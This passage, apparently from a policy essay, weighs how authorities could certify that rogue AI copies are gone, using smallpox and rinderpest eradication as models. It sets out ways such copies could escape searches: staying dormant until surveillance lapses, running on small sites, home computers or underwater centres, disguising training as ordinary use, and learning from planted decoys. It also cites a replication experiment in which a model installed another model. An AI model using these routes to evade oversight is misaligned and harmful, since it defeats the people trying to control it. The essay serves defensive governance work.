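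Defences improve only on machines that somebody updates, and Conficker survived for years on neglected ones. A dormant copy that started running again could also install a newer open model, as Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen in the replication experiment. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a harmful successor, even if it is harmless itself. An outdated copy might still be able to do that.

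Stored copies may lose their advantage, which is a good reason not to treat every one as an emergency. But this supports the claim that surviving copies are tolerable, not that none exist.

### Four findings that evidence could support

WHO certified only that smallpox had stopped spreading, and a commission on rogue AI could likewise certify something narrower than "gone". Researchers have proposed many ways to monitor AI hardware, mostly for treaties that would limit AI development. Using them to certify absence is an inference, and so are some of the findings below:

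| Possible finding | What it leaves open | What would revoke it | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No active copies above a stated size on audited hardware | Dormant copies, smaller populations and all other hardware | Discovery of a population that the audit should have found | Inference from rinderpest surveys, using hardware checks proposed for AI treaties |
| A full account of where the weights were held | Copies made before the records began or without a record | An unlisted copy or an unexplained gap in the records | Inference from laboratory stocks of smallpox and rinderpest virus |
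| Hardware that will not run unauthorized models | Older chips, home computers and misused permissions | A forged permission, or a chip that runs without one | Published proposals for licensing chips |
| Provisional absence, with permanent surveillance | Dormant copies and anything the surveillance misses | Any confirmed rogue copy, or surveillance that falls below its standard | Inference from rules and surveillance after smallpox and rinderpest certification |

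### Auditing the hardware

Auditors would first need to know where the hardware is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organization, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had matched only 15% of the chips to specific facilities. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so governments could probably find many more.

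Suppose auditors could perfectly inspect every chip with a known owner, and a single active copy was equally likely to be on any of the 20.2 million chips. They would have a 78% chance of finding it. If there is also a 20% chance that the copy is dormant, a clean audit raises confidence in worldwide absence from 50% to only about 73%. Even 73% is generous, because a rogue AI might deliberately use chips that nobody had listed.

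A finding limited to audited hardware avoids this problem. Auditors could choose chips at random and inspect them at unannounced times, as vets chose herds for blood tests. To have a 95% chance of detecting a rogue population that used 0.1% of the chips, they would need to inspect 2,995 chips. They would have to spread the sample across many sites, because rogue copies, like infected cattle, may be clustered. But 0.1% of 15.7 million chips is 15,700, so almost 2,000 copies could be running if each needs eight chips. A certificate would have to state this limit prominently.

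Extending the finding to hidden sites is much harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In the one analysis they rely on, software that classified satellite images missed all four of the smaller sites in its sample. A site with 100 such chips fits in a 12-metre container. Barnett notes that a frontier model can run on only a few chips. At eight chips per copy, a site just large enough for satellites to detect could run about 1,250 copies.

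This limit will probably get worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that chip performance per watt is growing by about 60% a year. At that rate, in five years a site using the same power could do about ten times as much computing.

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at any scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would struggle to find well-guarded underwater data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers such sites technically feasible but very demanding, and recommends combining several detection methods because none is enough alone. A few rogue copies would hardly need such a site, since they could run on ordinary home computers, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

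Auditors also need to know how well their methods work against deliberate concealment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested a power meter against attempts to disguise model training as everyday use. The best disguise escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. A commission could use such figures to estimate sensitivity against an AI that reacts to the search. But this meter detects the regular rhythm of training, so it would probably miss rogue copies that run without training anything.

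### Planting harmless copies to test the search

An independent team could plant harmless AI copies and see whether searchers found them, much as vaccinia samples were used to test smallpox laboratories. This idea is an inference from the disease record, since the works discussed here include no published proposal for certifying AI this way. Anthropic's simulated attacks do, however, apply a similar principle inside one company.

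The team could imitate an active copy by running a weak model that cannot break into anything, on a computer whose owner has agreed. It could imitate a dormant copy by storing a file of the right size and format with scrambled weights. The searchers should not know how many imitations there are or where they are.

If a team planted 59 copies and searchers found them all, the team could be 95% confident that the search finds at least 95% of copies like them. The same calculation gave the figure of 59 animals per herd in rinderpest surveys. Planted copies can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If searchers found eight real copies and 40 of 50 planted ones, they probably found about 80% of the real copies too, leaving roughly two.

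Both estimates depend on the planted copies being as hard to find as the real ones. A volunteer's computer is easier to search than a criminal's, and a test in a data centre doesn't show how well the team can search home computers. The team should therefore report separate results for rented machines, company servers and home computers, as OIE required separate samples for different livestock populations. A capable AI might also find the planted copies and learn from them what the searchers look for. The team would need a list of every planted copy so that it could remove them all afterwards, because any left behind might cause false alarms for years.

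### Accounting for the weights

A search for running copies cannot find weights stored on an offline drive, but records might show that nobody ever had a chance to copy them onto one. A commission would need to know every place that held the weights, who had access, when anyone copied them and what happened to each copy. It would also need to account for the agents' notes and instructions, since someone might keep those too.

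Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Developers usually train a frontier model with many copies of its weights on different hardware and save many intermediate versions. Tamper-proof records would help, but an attacker might reconstruct the weights from physical signals the hardware gives off. A developer could extract the weights from its own hardware more easily than an outsider could. A government that began monitoring the developer later could not rule out earlier theft.

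A complete account of the copies becomes less likely as the number of storage places grows. If each place independently has a 99% chance of reporting all its copies correctly, the chance that the whole account is complete is 90% for ten places and 37% for a hundred. Even when searching its own systems, OpenAI overlooked one model version for up to six days.

A commission could check the account against evidence that does not come from the developer. For instance, if a site's outgoing connections carried less data than the weights contain, the weights probably did not leave over the network, although someone could have compressed them first or carried them out on a drive. Such evidence would be most convincing for a model that one developer had kept on a few closely monitored machines since training began.

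An account of who holds copies is almost useless for open weights, because thousands of people may have downloaded them without keeping a record. Barnett thinks that authorities might stop further spread if only a small group had received the weights, but that verifying this would be extremely difficult. A complete list of laboratory stocks would likewise have missed the smallpox virus that Chinese variolators kept.

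### Chips that need permission to run

Authorities might not have to find a dormant copy if no computer would run it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI chips that could require a current licence to run. It argues that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to shut a chip down remotely, because the chip's owner could block a shutdown signal. An owner who blocked a licence renewal would only cause the licence to expire, which would stop the chip.

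*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give each chip a fixed amount of computation before it had to check in for more. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits throughout the chip, so that an attacker could not unlock it by defeating just one.

A general licence would do little against a rogue copy on a hacked server, because the server's owner would already have a valid licence. The chip would also have to check which model it was running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mentions licences for particular weights as future work. Even these licences could not distinguish an ordinary copy of an open model from a rogue copy of the same file.

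*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that built-in off-switches still need research and development. It also describes a design in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, so a task that normally takes an hour would take about four days. A rogue copy on such a chip would be much less dangerous, but it would still be running.

Existing chips are a bigger problem. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would provide only a tenth of the total after two years. But all of them would still exist except those that had broken or been scrapped, and a rogue copy needs only a few. Barnett and colleagues give their lowest readiness rating to making models that run only on particular hardware and to monitoring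 or restricting home computers.

To certify this kind of control, a commission would have to measure what share of suitable chips enforced the licences, including chips in home computers. It should also pay skilled attackers to try to defeat the mechanism. It should inspect the organization that issues licences, since a stolen signing key could unlock many chips at once. Countries would also have to cooperate. Axios reports that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed such chips in 2024, wanted countries with access to advanced chips to ensure that every such chip had the mechanism.

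### A finding that expires

A commission could also state that it has found no active copies, that dormant ones may exist, and that surveillance will continue. WHO's watch for smallpox after 1980 and OIE's rules for suspending the world's rinderpest-free status are models for this.

The commission would have to keep measuring how much hardware the surveillance covers, how many planted copies it finds and how quickly each warning reaches someone who can act. OpenAI's delay in July 2026 is a reason to test the speed of warnings separately. The commission should also measure how long it takes to shut down a rogue copy after an alarm, because a woken copy could multiply in the meantime.

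Permanent surveillance keeps copies dormant if they activate only when surveillance is relaxed. This protects people without raising confidence that the copies are gone, so the protection lasts only as long as the surveillance does. Smallpox surveillance in western Africa declined once American support ended, and a search that has found nothing for ten years would be an obvious target for budget cuts.

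The certificate should have an expiry date and be renewed only if auditors confirm that the search still meets its standard. If officials had to revoke it instead, they might delay because they did not want to admit that surveillance had weakened. With an expiry date, the certificate lapses even if nobody acts, just as a chip would stop working if its licence were not renewed.

Authorities could also use the certificate to decide which restrictions to lift. They might begin with those they could reimpose within hours, such as limits on renting large numbers of processors, and keep those that would take months to rebuild. If a dormant copy then became active, surveillance might detect it while authorities could still restore the lifted restrictions.
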